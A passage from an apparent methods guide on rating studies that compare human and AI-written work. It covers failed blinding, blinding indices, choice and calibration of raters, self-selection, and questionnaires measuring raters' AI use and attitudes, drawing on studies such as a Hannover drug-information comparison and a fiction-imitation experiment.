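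Finally, researchers should not tell raters how many pieces came from AI. Liu's reviewers read 24 AI proposals and 8 human ones without knowing the ratio. Some seem to have assumed a ratio anyway, since one reviewer guessed "AI" after having "already selected two humans". Hiding the ratio can therefore distort guesses too. If most of the pieces are from AI, raters who expect an even split will call too many of the AI pieces human.

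Even mentioning AI can prompt raters to look for it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 recent studies of whether people can recognise AI-made material. In one, participants who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. That experiment had only 21 participants, but its result is a reason to tell raters only that the pieces come from "a range of sources" and to explain the purpose afterwards.

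Some raters will guess the source even when it is hidden. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), 20 language-technology researchers compared human passages with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. The questions were about qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness, but most of the five raters interviewed afterwards had formed a view about which version came from the AI.

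### When blinding fails for only some raters

Hiding the source can work for some raters and not others. In Russell's study, the five raters who frequently used AI for writing recognised nearly all the AI articles, while the other four were close to guessing. If raters like these also scored the articles, only the second group would be blind to the source in practice.

This can create a difference between groups that have the same attitude to AI. Suppose every rater takes 0.4 points off any article they believe AI wrote. The effect on the AI gap is then

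−0.4 × (share of AI work they call AI − share of human work they call AI).

The frequent users correctly identified 92.7% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human ones, so the effect is −0.4 × (0.927 − 0.033) = −0.36. For the others, who flagged 56.7% and 52.5%, it is −0.4 × (0.567 − 0.525) = −0.02. Both groups apply the same penalty to articles they think are AI-written, but the others apply it to human articles almost as often as to AI ones, so it barely changes the difference between the two sets of scores. A researcher who looked only at the scores might conclude that using AI makes people judge it more harshly.

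Frequent users in general may not recognise AI text this well. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* found no link between frequency of use and accuracy. Both studies used GPT-4o, so the AI model does not explain the disagreement, but the studies differed in most other ways.

| | Russell and colleagues | *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters | Nine, five of whom had passed a recognition test | 254 Czech speakers with an average age of 24 |
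| Measure of AI use | How often, with which tools, and whether for writing | How often, for any purpose |
| Texts | English articles of about 640 words | Czech excerpts of about 100 words |
| GPT-4o's task | Write an article from a title and subtitle | Continue a person's text after reading 500 words of it |
| Rater's task | Judge one article at a time | Pick the human text from a pair |
| Accuracy | 94.7% for frequent users, 52.1% for the others | 55.4%, or 65.1% with feedback after each pair |

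The Czech participants who got no feedback were about as accurate as Russell's less experienced raters. The frequent users among them did no better than the rest, which needs explaining.

The way Russell's team found its frequent users probably explains much of this. One of their first five raters, who edited AI text daily, was almost perfect, so they looked for more people like that. They recruited ten professional editors and writers who often used AI, and kept only those who passed a short test and then got at least 90% of the 60 articles right. Four of the ten did. The 92.7% therefore describes people chosen for their accuracy, measured on the same articles that were used to choose them. Their skill was real, since they caught 94% and 95% of the AI articles in the next two batches, which were new to them. But the average frequent user may be well below that standard. (How far below is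 hard to say, because five of the ten dropped out on a test of only five unusually difficult articles.)

The kind of AI use also seems to matter. One of Russell's four less accurate raters worked in finance and operations and used AI every day, but not for writing.

The Czech texts were also harder to identify, because a hundred words contain fewer clues than a whole article and GPT-4o had just been given 500 words of the style it had to continue. Language by itself is a weaker explanation. Wang and colleagues tested 19 people who worked with language models, each in their native language, and found an average accuracy of 87.6% across nine languages. These participants did no better than chance on short Arabic tweets and Vietnamese encyclopedia articles, so experience doesn't help with every kind of text.

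The Czech result also doesn't rule out a moderate effect of frequent use. Daily users could still have about twice the odds of a correct answer as people who never use AI, by a rough calculation from the confidence interval reported for participants without feedback. That would mean, for example, 67% correct instead of 50%, a difference large enough to matter in a rating study but far smaller than the one Russell found.

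Published averages are a poor guide to how well a particular panel will recognise AI-produced work. Most of the studies in Ramos's review found accuracy near chance, but results ranged from 28% to 100%. Accuracy varied widely even for similar material. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, while 17 medical school admissions readers were 56% accurate. Researchers have to measure recognition directly because they can't infer it from how often their raters use AI.

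### The Hannover drug-information study

Krichevsky and colleagues followed several of the usual steps for blinding, but it still failed almost completely. The drug information centre at Hannover Medical School answers questions about medication, mostly from the hospital's own doctors. The researchers took 70 consecutive questions from 2023 and put each one to GPT-3.5, then the free version of ChatGPT. They asked in German and gave no instructions about length or role.

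Three evaluators then saw each question with both answers, in random order and labelled "response A" and "response B". They were two junior doctors, with one and four years' experience, and a specialist with 23 years' experience. All three gave the physicians' answers a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information and the chatbot's a median of 2. They preferred the physicians' answer in 97% to 100% of cases and correctly identified the chatbot's answer in 98.6% to 100%.

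Length was an easy clue to the source of an answer. The median chatbot answer had 186 words and the median physician answer 77. Three-quarters of the physicians' answers had 125 words or fewer, and three-quarters of the chatbot's had 122 or more. An evaluator could therefore have correctly identified the source of about three-quarters of the answers from word count alone, and probably more by comparing the two answers to each question. The evaluators had also co-written the paper, and may have known from earlier research that chatbots gave longer answers. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators were in effect not blind.

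GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so these scores don't show what AI can do now. The study is still useful as an example of a question that can come up in any rating study: if raters knew which answers were the chatbot's and nearly always preferred the others, were they biased?

Even if evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers, that alone does not show that recognition affected their scores. Some of the answers contained serious mistakes. One described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. Another described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. An evaluator who notices such a mistake has good reason both to give a low score and to suspect a chatbot, so the two could occur together even if the suspicion did not affect the score.

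Raters can also guess that a work is AI-produced because they think it is poor. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 critical reviews of bestselling books on Amazon and found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" to mean generic or shallow, without offering evidence of how the author had worked. The Czech participants similarly tended to assume that a person had written whichever text they found easier to read, although they found the AI text easier about 70% of the time.

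One of the Hannover results also counts against a general prejudice, because knowing the source did not lower every score for at least one evaluator. The doctor with four years' experience recognised all 70 chatbot answers, yet rated the language of the two sets about equally. The other two evaluators gave the chatbot lower scores for language.

The preference for the physicians was probably justified, but the study can't show how much of the three-point difference in quality came from the answers themselves. The evaluators reported factual errors in 33% to 56% of the chatbot's answers and 6% to 17% of the physicians'. They may have searched harder for mistakes in answers they knew came from the chatbot. It would have helped to ask the chatbot for a short reply to a hospital doctor, show the answers one at a time and recruit evaluators from outside the research team.

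### Recognition without a difference in scores

Liu and colleagues found that reviewers could usually tell AI proposals from human ones but gave both almost the same average score. Eight researchers each wrote a one-page proposal for a project in physics or astronomy, and three AI models from mid-2025 wrote proposals for the same projects. Four reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. They correctly identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. The AI proposals averaged 3.51 and the human proposals 3.52.

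These reviewers evidently did not give low scores to everything they recognised as AI work, but they may still have been biased. The averages could also be equal if the AI proposals were somewhat better and the reviewers took points off for suspected AI authorship.

The averages are also imprecise. Scores for the eight human proposals had a standard deviation of 0.59, so the standard error of their average is about 0.2. The comparison could easily have missed a true difference of a few tenths of a point. The reviewers rated the human proposal higher in five of the eight projects, and the AI proposals did best where the human one was weak. A comparison with eight different researchers might have favoured either side.

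### Why scores should come before guesses

Liu's reviewers guessed the source of each proposal before scoring it, which could have affected the scores. A reviewer who has just written "AI" has in effect labelled the proposal, and labels can change scores even when they are false. The reviewer may also look for faults that fit the guess. Asking reviewers to guess also reveals what the study is about.

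Liu's team tried scoring first only with AI reviewers. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored the proposals before guessing their source, it gave the AI proposals an average of 4.51 and the human ones 3.50, compared with 4.41 and 3.47 in the standard procedure. The order hardly changed the AI reviewer's scores, but people may respond differently.

Raters who score a piece before guessing its source may guess "human" to match a high score. Scoring first therefore makes the guesses harder to interpret, but it protects the scores, which are what the study is for. Ideally, raters finish all their scoring before they guess at all, because guessing after the first piece will make them look for signs of AI in the second. The researchers can then show the pieces again and ask raters to guess the source of each one, or of a random few if there are many.

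It also helps to ask raters for the reasons behind their guesses. "It called an insulin a painkiller" suggests that the rater guessed from the quality of the answer, while "it used the word *testament*" suggests that the rater guessed from its style. Raters' confidence is less informative. Russell's four less experienced raters did about as well as chance, but their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. Among the Czech participants who got no feedback, those who felt surer of an answer were more likely to be wrong.

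### Measuring recognition with a blinding index

Medical researchers have long had the same problem, since patients in a drug trial may work out whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed a measure that many trials now use. As *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* sets it out, researchers calculate it separately for each group of patients. In a rating study, the groups are the AI pieces and the human pieces, and for each of them

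blinding index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all guesses.

"Don't know" answers count only in the denominator. The index is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong, and about 0 if raters guess at random. In the physics study, it is 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58 for AI proposals and 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 for human ones.

There is no natural cutoff for deciding that blinding has failed. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, counts a group as unblinded at 0.2 or above. A chiropractic trial, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, accepts values up to 0.30. The acupuncture study also notes that "unblinded" here means only that people guessed right more often, not that concealment broke down. A patient who recovers quickly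 may correctly guess that they got the drug, just as a rater may correctly guess "AI" from a real mistake in the work.

The index also assumes that perfectly blind people would choose both answers equally often. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises this assumption, because people can have prior beliefs and the groups can differ in size. Both problems arise in rating studies. In the physics study, a reviewer who called every proposal AI would have been right 75% of the time. That reviewer's index would be 1 for AI proposals and −1 for human ones, even though they had recognised nothing.

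The simple index avoids this by taking the share of AI pieces that raters call AI and subtracting the share of human pieces that they call AI. It is 0 for the reviewer who always says "AI", and 0.79 − 0.28 = 0.51 for the actual panel. The same difference is in brackets in the earlier example with the 0.4-point penalty, so the index is the fraction of a penalty for suspected AI work that appears in the AI gap.

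| Raters | Bang's index, AI work | Bang's index, human work | Simple index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu's reviewers | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Russell's frequent users | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Russell's other raters | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Krichevsky's evaluators | 0.97 to 1 | 0.97 to 1 | 0.97 to 1 |

The simple index leaves out "don't know" answers. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains that people may choose that answer to appear balanced, even when they have a suspicion. In a rating study, it is probably better to require a guess.

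Both indices were designed for trials in which each patient guesses once, but Liu's four reviewers made 32 guesses each. Treating all 128 guesses as independent would give a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.74 for the AI proposals. That interval is too narrow because each reviewer's habits affect 32 guesses. The reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%, so four other reviewers might have done much better or worse. A reviewer's guesses can also depend on one another, as they did for the reviewer who kept count of the human proposals.

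Researchers should therefore calculate the index for each rater and report all the values. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone recognised some of the work, or that half the panel recognised all of it and the other half none. To get a confidence interval, they can repeatedly draw raters at random from the panel, keeping each rater's guesses together, and measure how much the average varies. With only four raters, even this method will give a very rough interval.

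### What to do when raters recognise the work

A pilot is the easiest way to discover whether raters can recognise the source. Before the main study, researchers can show the prepared pieces to a few people who regularly edit AI text and ask them to identify the source and explain how they did it. The researchers can then fix clues such as length or layout, but should leave in factual mistakes and empty phrases, because those are part of the work being rated.

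The main analysis should include all raters, even those who correctly guessed the source, and should show the recognition results next to the scores for each group of raters. Leaving out those who guessed correctly would usually make the results worse. Some of them recognised the AI work because they noticed real faults in it, so excluding them would favour the AI. It would also remove a larger share of experienced AI users than of other raters.

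A rough calculation can then show whether recognition could have changed the conclusion. If Liu's reviewers took 0.4 points off every proposal they believed to be AI-written, the AI proposals' average score would fall by 0.4 × 0.51, or about 0.2 points, relative to the human ones. AI proposals that scored the same as human ones could then actually be 0.2 points better. The 0.4 is invented, but a separate label experiment with similar raters can provide a more realistic penalty. That penalty may still be too large, since raters who only suspect AI may react less strongly than raters who have been told.

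The same calculation supports the evaluators' verdict in the Hannover study. They recognised the source of nearly everything, so any penalty would have affected the comparison almost in full. But to explain the whole difference in quality, the penalty would have had to be about three points on a five-point scale, far more than label experiments have found. Cao and Zhou's translation students, for example, took off about 1.3 points out of 15. Prejudice may have widened the gap, but there would probably have been one without it.

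When the AI gap is small and recognition is high, no such calculation will settle the question. Researchers can then rewrite the instructions to the AI, prepare new pieces and recruit new raters. If raters still recognise the work, researchers can state the source openly and measure the label effect with a crossed design, or rely more on checkable mistakes. Blinding cannot remove a dislike of the style itself, which trained writers may have for literary reasons. Researchers whose raters recognised most of the work should report that they withheld the source and give the recognition rate, instead of simply calling the ratings blind.

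## Choosing and preparing the raters

The choice of raters depends on what the researchers want to know. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that writes leaflets about heart medication. To find out whether its doctors would be willing to hand them out, it should ask a range of those doctors. To find out whether patients would find them clear, it should ask patients, including some who read poorly or distrust AI. To find out whether the doses are right, it needs a pharmacist with reference works and enough time to check every number, because even a hundred patients could trust a leaflet that gives the wrong dose.

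Readers can like a text because of something false in it. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked students to rate the argument in two short Chinese texts on the same topic, one by a student and the other by Wenxin Yiyan, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The chatbot had made up the research it cited, but students who preferred its text tended to praise its evidence.

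### Trained and general readers in one experiment

In the fiction experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, three MFA-trained writers imitated each of 50 authors. They worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage to write. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete books.

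Three of the 28 MFA readers and about 20 of the 516 general readers judged each pair. Readers saw only the pair when judging quality, but when judging style they also saw the original author's passage and picked the excerpt closer to it. The table gives the odds ratio for each comparison and, in brackets, the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt.

| AI excerpt | Question | MFA readers | General readers |
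| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI excerpt 58% of the time, its odds are 0.58 ÷ 0.42, or about 1.37, and the human excerpt's odds are 0.42 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.73. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio of 1.87 in the table. Readers chose the AI excerpt only 1.37 times as often as the human one, though the odds ratio is easily misread as meaning 1.87 times as often. In this experiment, the square root of the odds ratio is how many times as often readers chose the AI excerpt, so the 5.42 means that general readers chose it about 2.3 times as often as the human one.

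The panels' disagreement about prompted text also depended on the model. MFA readers picked GPT-4o's and Gemini's excerpts in 19% of quality comparisons, but Claude's in 43%, which is too close to an even split to show a preference. General readers picked GPT-4o's in 62%, Claude's in 60% and Gemini's in 50%. A study of Claude alone would have found a much smaller difference between the panels than a study of GPT-4o alone.

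### Whether trained readers object to flaws or to AI

MFA readers may have rejected the prompted AI text for its flaws, such as clichés, or because they recognised it as AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked into this using Pangram, a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-generated, from 0 to 1. In the comparisons with prompted AI, the odds that an MFA reader would choose an excerpt for quality were about 7.5 times as high if it scored 0 as if it scored 1. General readers were slightly more likely to choose excerpts with higher scores.

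This mostly repeats the result in the table, so it doesn't show that trained readers penalize text for sounding like AI. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and none of the human ones, so readers who prefer human excerpts will necessarily prefer excerpts with low Pangram scores. The numbers also match, since 1 ÷ 7.5 is the 0.13 in the table. Pangram flagged only about one of the 30 AI excerpts produced after fine-tuning, which is far too few to estimate a penalty from.

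The difference between the three models is better evidence. Since Pangram missed only 3% of the prompted excerpts, it must have flagged at least nine in ten of Claude's. If MFA readers had rejected whatever sounded like AI, they should have rejected Claude's excerpts about as often as the others. They rejected Claude's much less often, which suggests that they were judging the writing. But Claude's prose may be harder for people to recognise as AI than it is for Pangram.

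Readers also had to explain each choice in a few sentences. All three MFA readers who compared a human imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte with one by GPT-4o preferred the human one. Their objections to GPT-4o's version were ones a writing teacher might raise about a student's story: two disliked a comparison with an overcooked noodle, two disliked one with tarot cards, and two said the ending explained what the passage had already made clear.

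But people can also find reasons to fit a verdict they have already reached. Cun's students all rated the same two texts. Those who preferred the human text called it well reasoned and the AI text poorly supported, while those who preferred the AI text said roughly the reverse. An MFA reader who suspected a text was written by AI could likewise have searched it for a bad simile and found one.

To count clichés, Chakrabarty and colleagues had an AI model list candidates in each excerpt and kept those that two of the researchers independently accepted. Clichés and two other features of style together accounted for 25.4% of the link between Pangram's score and MFA readers' choices, compared with 16.4% for clichés alone. The rest could come from flaws that these features don't capture, or from readers recognizing AI writing.

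Fine-tuning removed both clichés and signs of AI, so the reversal that followed doesn't show which change won over the MFA readers. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward phrases in the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them.

General readers' choices suggest that fine-tuning improved the writing somewhat. These readers had not penalised prompted AI text, yet they chose GPT-4o's writing for quality more often after fine-tuning, 70% of the time compared with 62% before. Among MFA readers, the figure rose from 19% to 58%. The MFA readers may care more about whatever improved, or they may no longer have recognised the AI. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers fine-tuned the model for only 30 of the 50 authors.

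To separate the two explanations, researchers could add clichés to human excerpts, changing nothing else, and see whether trained readers marked them down as much as clichéd AI ones. They could also ask readers, after all the scoring, which excerpts they thought AI had written. On the present evidence, real flaws probably explain a good part of the MFA readers' preference, and recognizing AI writing may explain some of the rest.

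### What different readers value

If trained readers respond to the writing itself, they must want something different from it than general readers do. Marco and colleagues found support for this when they sorted 101 readers from five datasets into two groups by which features of a story best predicted their preferences. They didn't use the readers' backgrounds, yet lay readers mostly ended up in one group and critics and writers in the other.

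The stories that critics and writers favoured were less cheerful on average, varied more in feeling and moved less predictably from one sentence to the next. The AI stories that business students often preferred had longer sentences and a wider vocabulary, but scored as easier to read.

Literature students fell into both groups. A researcher who recruits "people with literary training" could therefore get either set of preferences, or a mixture that changes from one panel to the next. Specifying the kind of experience that matters, such as having chosen stories for a magazine, is safer than relying on a degree.

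Readers in the five datasets filled in different rating forms, so the differences between these groups are not purely differences in taste. The business students scored qualities such as readability and attractiveness, while critics of the *New Yorker* stories answered 14 yes-or-no questions adapted from a test of creativity. Some of what readers seemed to value may reflect what the researchers asked them about.

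The method also can't rule out that critics recognized the AI stories as AI-written. Many of these stories were cheerful and predictable, and critics may have marked them down because they dislike those qualities or because they took those qualities as signs of AI. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets don't let them account for readers' earlier exposure to AI writing.

### Raters with something at stake

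The 28 MFA readers in the fiction experiment had also written the human excerpts. None of them judged their own work, but they were comparing their peers' writing with AI writing that could compete with their own. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, an earlier report on the same experiment, describes interviews with 21 of them after they learned which excerpts were AI-written. They saw AI's abilities as a threat to their livelihoods, and one, who had expected to recognize AI writing, was horrified.

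In a blind rating, a rater's stake in the result can affect only how they rate texts they think they recognise. The writers preferred the fine-tuned AI excerpts despite their stake, so it didn't decide every comparison. It could have had more effect on their ratings of the prompted excerpts, which were probably easier to recognise.

The readers and the human writers also had the same kind of training. Graduates of writing programmes may like the style those programmes teach, whether or not they feel threatened by AI. Ratings from magazine editors without an MFA would help check this.

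Excluding everyone whose work competes with AI would rule out most working specialists in many fields. It is more practical to add some specialists with less to lose, such as retired editors, and to ask all raters after scoring whether they stand to gain or lose from AI. Some may stand to gain because they work for companies that sell AI tools. If the working and retired editors give similar scores, professional self-interest is a less likely explanation for the result.

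Researchers should not act as raters in their own study, because they know what it is testing. They did so in the Hannover and physics studies. They can still test the rating form on a few pieces that the main study won't use. Researchers should also avoid raters who depend on them. Cun's team recruited students from classes the researchers taught and supervised them while they rated. Some students may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted.

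### Volunteers who already like AI

A large survey can still attract mainly people with a particular view. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment at AAAI-26, a major AI research conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review along with its human reviews. The organisers then invited authors and committee members to fill in a voluntary questionnaire about each review, and received 5,834 responses. On a five-point scale, AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine questions, with the largest lead (0.67 points) on finding technical errors. Human reviews scored higher on the other three, which included not overemphasising minor issues.

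Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have affected these results. Of those who answered the questions about AI reviews, 57.8% said they had expected such reviews to be useful, but the share among all conference participants may have been different. If only 40% of all participants had expected AI reviews to be useful, and they were twice as likely as the rest to respond, they would make up 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, of the respondents.

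Self-selection on that scale is plausible because at most about 5% of the committee responded. Its more than 28,000 members returned 1,434 questionnaires about AI reviews. Still, strong opponents of AI also had a reason to respond, and many of the written comments objected to AI reviewing on principle. People also reported their expectations only after seeing the reviews, so some who were impressed may have remembered being more optimistic than they had been.

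The two kinds of review were also rated by different mixes of people. Authors supplied 29% of the responses about AI reviews and 65% of those about human reviews. If authors scored every review half a point lower than committee members did, perhaps because the reviews criticised their own papers, AI reviews would score 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.29), or about 0.18 points, higher than human reviews without being any better. That is too little to explain the 0.67-point lead, but it could matter for the smaller differences. Having each respondent rate both kinds of review for the same paper would avoid the problem.

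Collecting more volunteers doesn't remove self-selection bias. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI. The margin of error is tiny, but everyone who took part had chosen to take a quiz about AI writing.

Researchers can reduce self-selection by inviting people to "rate short essays" without mentioning AI. They should pay raters enough that people with no interest in AI will take part. If they have a full list of the people they want to study, such as a hospital's doctors, they can invite a random sample and send reminders to those who don't reply.

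### Mixed panels and quotas

A mixed panel deliberately includes several kinds of raters. Researchers should report each group's result separately, because a combined average depends on how many people of each kind they happened to recruit. In the fiction experiment, three MFA readers and 19 general readers judged the quality of each pair with a prompted AI excerpt. The MFA readers chose the AI excerpt 27% of the time, and the general readers chose it 57% of the time. Averaging all 22 judgements gives the AI 53% of choices, but giving the two groups equal weight gives it 42%.

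Majority voting also tends to exaggerate raters' preferences. Individual MFA readers chose the human excerpt over prompted AI in 73% of quality comparisons. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* counted the majority verdict of the three readers for each pair, which raised the human excerpt's win rate to 82.7%. If each reader independently has a 73% chance of choosing the human excerpt, at least two out of three will choose it about 82% of the time.

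Each group also has to be large enough for the comparison researchers want to make, because a small panel can make two groups appear to agree. The earlier report used 131 general readers and found no clear difference between their preference for the fine-tuned AI and the experts' (69% and 62% by majority vote). With 516 general readers and individual judgements, the difference (70% and 58%) was clear.

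To compare raters with different AI experience, researchers can set a quota, a fixed number of raters of each kind, because open recruitment may bring in almost no one who hasn't used AI. In a second study, Cun and colleagues recruited 233 volunteers at a Chinese university, all of whom had used generative AI.

Unequal groups also make a comparison less precise. Suppose that individual raters' AI gaps have a standard deviation of half a point. With 100 non-users and 100 regular users, researchers can estimate the difference between the groups' average gaps to within about 0.14 points. With the same number of raters split into 20 non-users and 180 regular users, the margin of error grows to about 0.23 points. But equal quotas over-represent a rare group, so researchers who want one figure for a whole population must weight each group by its share of that population.

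Researchers should fill these quotas separately for experts and non-experts. If most of the experts are non-users and most of the general readers use AI every day, either expertise or AI experience could explain a difference in their ratings. Differences in pay and effort matter as well. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid MFA readers $75 for every ten quality comparisons and general readers about $15 an hour. In the earlier report, the experts' explanations averaged 126 words, compared with 79 for the non-experts. Greater care by the MFA readers may partly explain why they disagreed with the general readers.

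Quality checks can also change the mix of raters after recruitment. The researchers excluded readers who had used AI to write their explanations, which makes sense when the aim is to collect human judgements. But this rule only removes people who use AI, and probably removes more of the heavy users. Researchers who apply such a rule should report how many raters it removed from each experience group.

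Filling a quota doesn't make users and non-users of AI tools alike in other ways, such as age, so the self-selection problem in Gai's experiment remains.

### Rubrics and practice items

Raters given the same rubric, a written list of what to consider, may still apply it differently. In the fiction experiment, both panels used a rating form that listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as things to consider, but they reached opposite verdicts on the prompted text.

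The readers' explanations in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* suggest why. General readers often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow, while experts wrote about the narrator's voice and how particular images worked. One general reader complained of unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for writing them. Both groups could fairly say they were judging effectiveness.

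A more detailed rubric would probably bring the panels' ratings closer together, but partly by imposing one group's standard on the other. Taking points off for cliché applies the trained readers' standard, while rewarding ease of reading applies the general readers'. The purpose of the study should determine which standard to use. A rubric for correctness is easier to write because raters can check specific facts, such as whether a leaflet states the right maximum dose.

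Calibration prepares raters more thoroughly than a rubric alone. Raters score a few practice pieces separately, compare their scores and discuss the largest differences before starting the real work. The practice pieces should include both human and AI work, without labels. Researchers should not reveal the sources during practice, because the Czech participants described earlier got better at spotting AI text when they received feedback.

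Calibration may make raters more consistent without making them less biased. Its most obvious benefit is bringing strict and lenient raters closer together, but differences in strictness largely cancel out when the AI gap is calculated, as explained earlier. If most of a panel shares a prejudice, discussion could spread it to the others.

Cun and colleagues tested a form of preparation other than calibration. Eighty undergraduates heard a 30-minute lecture on logical argument before rating the two texts from 1 to 5, and 49 graduate students rated them without it.

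| | With lecture | Without lecture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI text | 3.46 | 3.56 |
| Human text | 3.78 | 4.20 |
| AI gap | −0.32 | −0.64 |

Cun and colleagues found that students who had heard the lecture scored the AI text about the same as students who had not, but scored the human text lower. The human text was lively but weakly argued, so the lecture may have helped students notice its faults. The students who had heard the lecture also gave reasons that had more to do with the argument and less with personal feeling.

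However, the halved gap is weak evidence that preparation reduces bias. The 95% interval for the change in the gap, roughly calculated from the reported variances, is about −0.1 to +0.8 points, so the change could be due to chance. The researchers also assigned the lecture to whole classes instead of individual students, and the groups differed in level and course. At least 90% of each group correctly identified the AI text when asked afterwards, so few of the ratings were blind in practice. Cun and colleagues conclude that the lecture had a limited effect and did not change students' opinions about whether AI can think.

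Their experiment also can't show whether preparation makes raters with different backgrounds more alike, because it didn't compare how preparation affected regular and occasional AI users. To test that, researchers could recruit non-users and regular users and randomly assign half of each group to calibration. If calibration reduces the effect of AI experience, the two groups' AI gaps should differ less among calibrated raters than among uncalibrated ones. Researchers who calibrate their raters for consistency should still report each group's results separately.

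## Measuring AI experience and attitudes

To compare raters who use AI with raters who don't, researchers need a more specific question than "Are you familiar with AI?" That question doesn't separate experience from attitude or expertise, and it is a poor measure even of experience. An accountant who uses a chatbot every day, a teacher who last tried one in 2023, and an engineer who understands how the models work but rarely uses them could all answer yes.

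The question also leaves out what people use AI for, which seemed to matter in Russell's study. People have different standards for "familiar", so a programmer who works with AI specialists may say no, while someone who has asked a chatbot for a few recipes may say yes. If the people who say yes have a smaller AI gap, the researchers won't know which of their characteristics is associated with it.

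### A short questionnaire

The six questions below can measure these things separately. They are worded for raters who will score answers to questions about heart medication, some written by doctors and some by an AI system.

| What it records | Sample question | Possible answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | In the past three months, how often did you use an AI tool such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini? | Never; a few times in all; about weekly; most days; many times a day |
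| Use for this kind of task | In the past three months, how often did you use AI to write or check medical information? | The same five |
| Tools and recency | Which AI tool did you use most for this, and when did you last use it? | Tool, version if known, free or paid, month and year |
| Professional stake | How would wider use of AI for this work affect your job or income? | Harm it; make no difference; help it; don't know |
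| Attitude | Overall, what is your opinion of AI? | Five points, from very unfavourable to very favourable |
| Domain familiarity, after each piece | How well did you know this subject before you read the answer? | Five points, from not at all to very well |

The frequency question covers a fixed period because people asked "How often do you use AI?" may average over years in which their habits changed. Naming some tools also helps. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of exercise-coaching chatbots, named the same three tools when asking participants how often they used such tools. If raters are likely to use AI inside other software, such as a word processor, the question should mention that too.

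Asking raters whether they have used AI for the kind of task being studied can reveal differences that a general question about AI use misses. Wang, Karwankar and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis*, tested a tool that helps researchers collect and label social-media posts. Of their 18 participants, 17 had used AI chatbots, but only four had used AI to label or tag data, which was a large part of their work in the study.

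The attitude question should be about AI specifically, rather than technology in general. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, had 201 people rate human and AI pictures and measured their attitudes to media and technology in general, with a scale that also covers switching between tasks. Someone can love their phone and resent AI art, so a weak link between such a score and the ratings would reveal little about attitudes to AI. It is often worth adding a second question about AI in the particular kind of work being rated, since a doctor, for example, may welcome AI for typing up notes but oppose it for advising patients.

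Researchers should ask raters after each piece how familiar they are with its subject, because expertise varies even within a field. A cardiologist who knows beta blockers well may know little about how they interact with a rare antifungal drug. Researchers can then compare each rater's scores on familiar and unfamiliar subjects, so differences between raters can't explain the result. The question doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't reveal that the study is about AI.

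It is less clear whether familiarity improves judgement. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced 120 management papers to their central ideas and asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort eight ideas each into four tiers of quality. A rating counted as correct if it matched the standing of the journal that had published the paper. For each idea, the experts also rated their familiarity with the topic and their confidence from 1 to 5. They were correct 36.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and neither familiarity nor confidence nor career stage predicted accuracy.

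A journal's standing is only a rough guide to an idea's quality. With 384 expert ratings, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about ten percentage points between familiar and unfamiliar topics. Still, I would not give extra weight to scores from raters who say they know the subject.

A rater may also know the piece already, and could then recognise the human version without a label. Haverals and Martin asked all 556 participants about *Exercises in Style* and found that 8.3% had read it and another 23.0% had heard of it. Excluding these people did not change the main result.

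### Attitude scales and literacy scales

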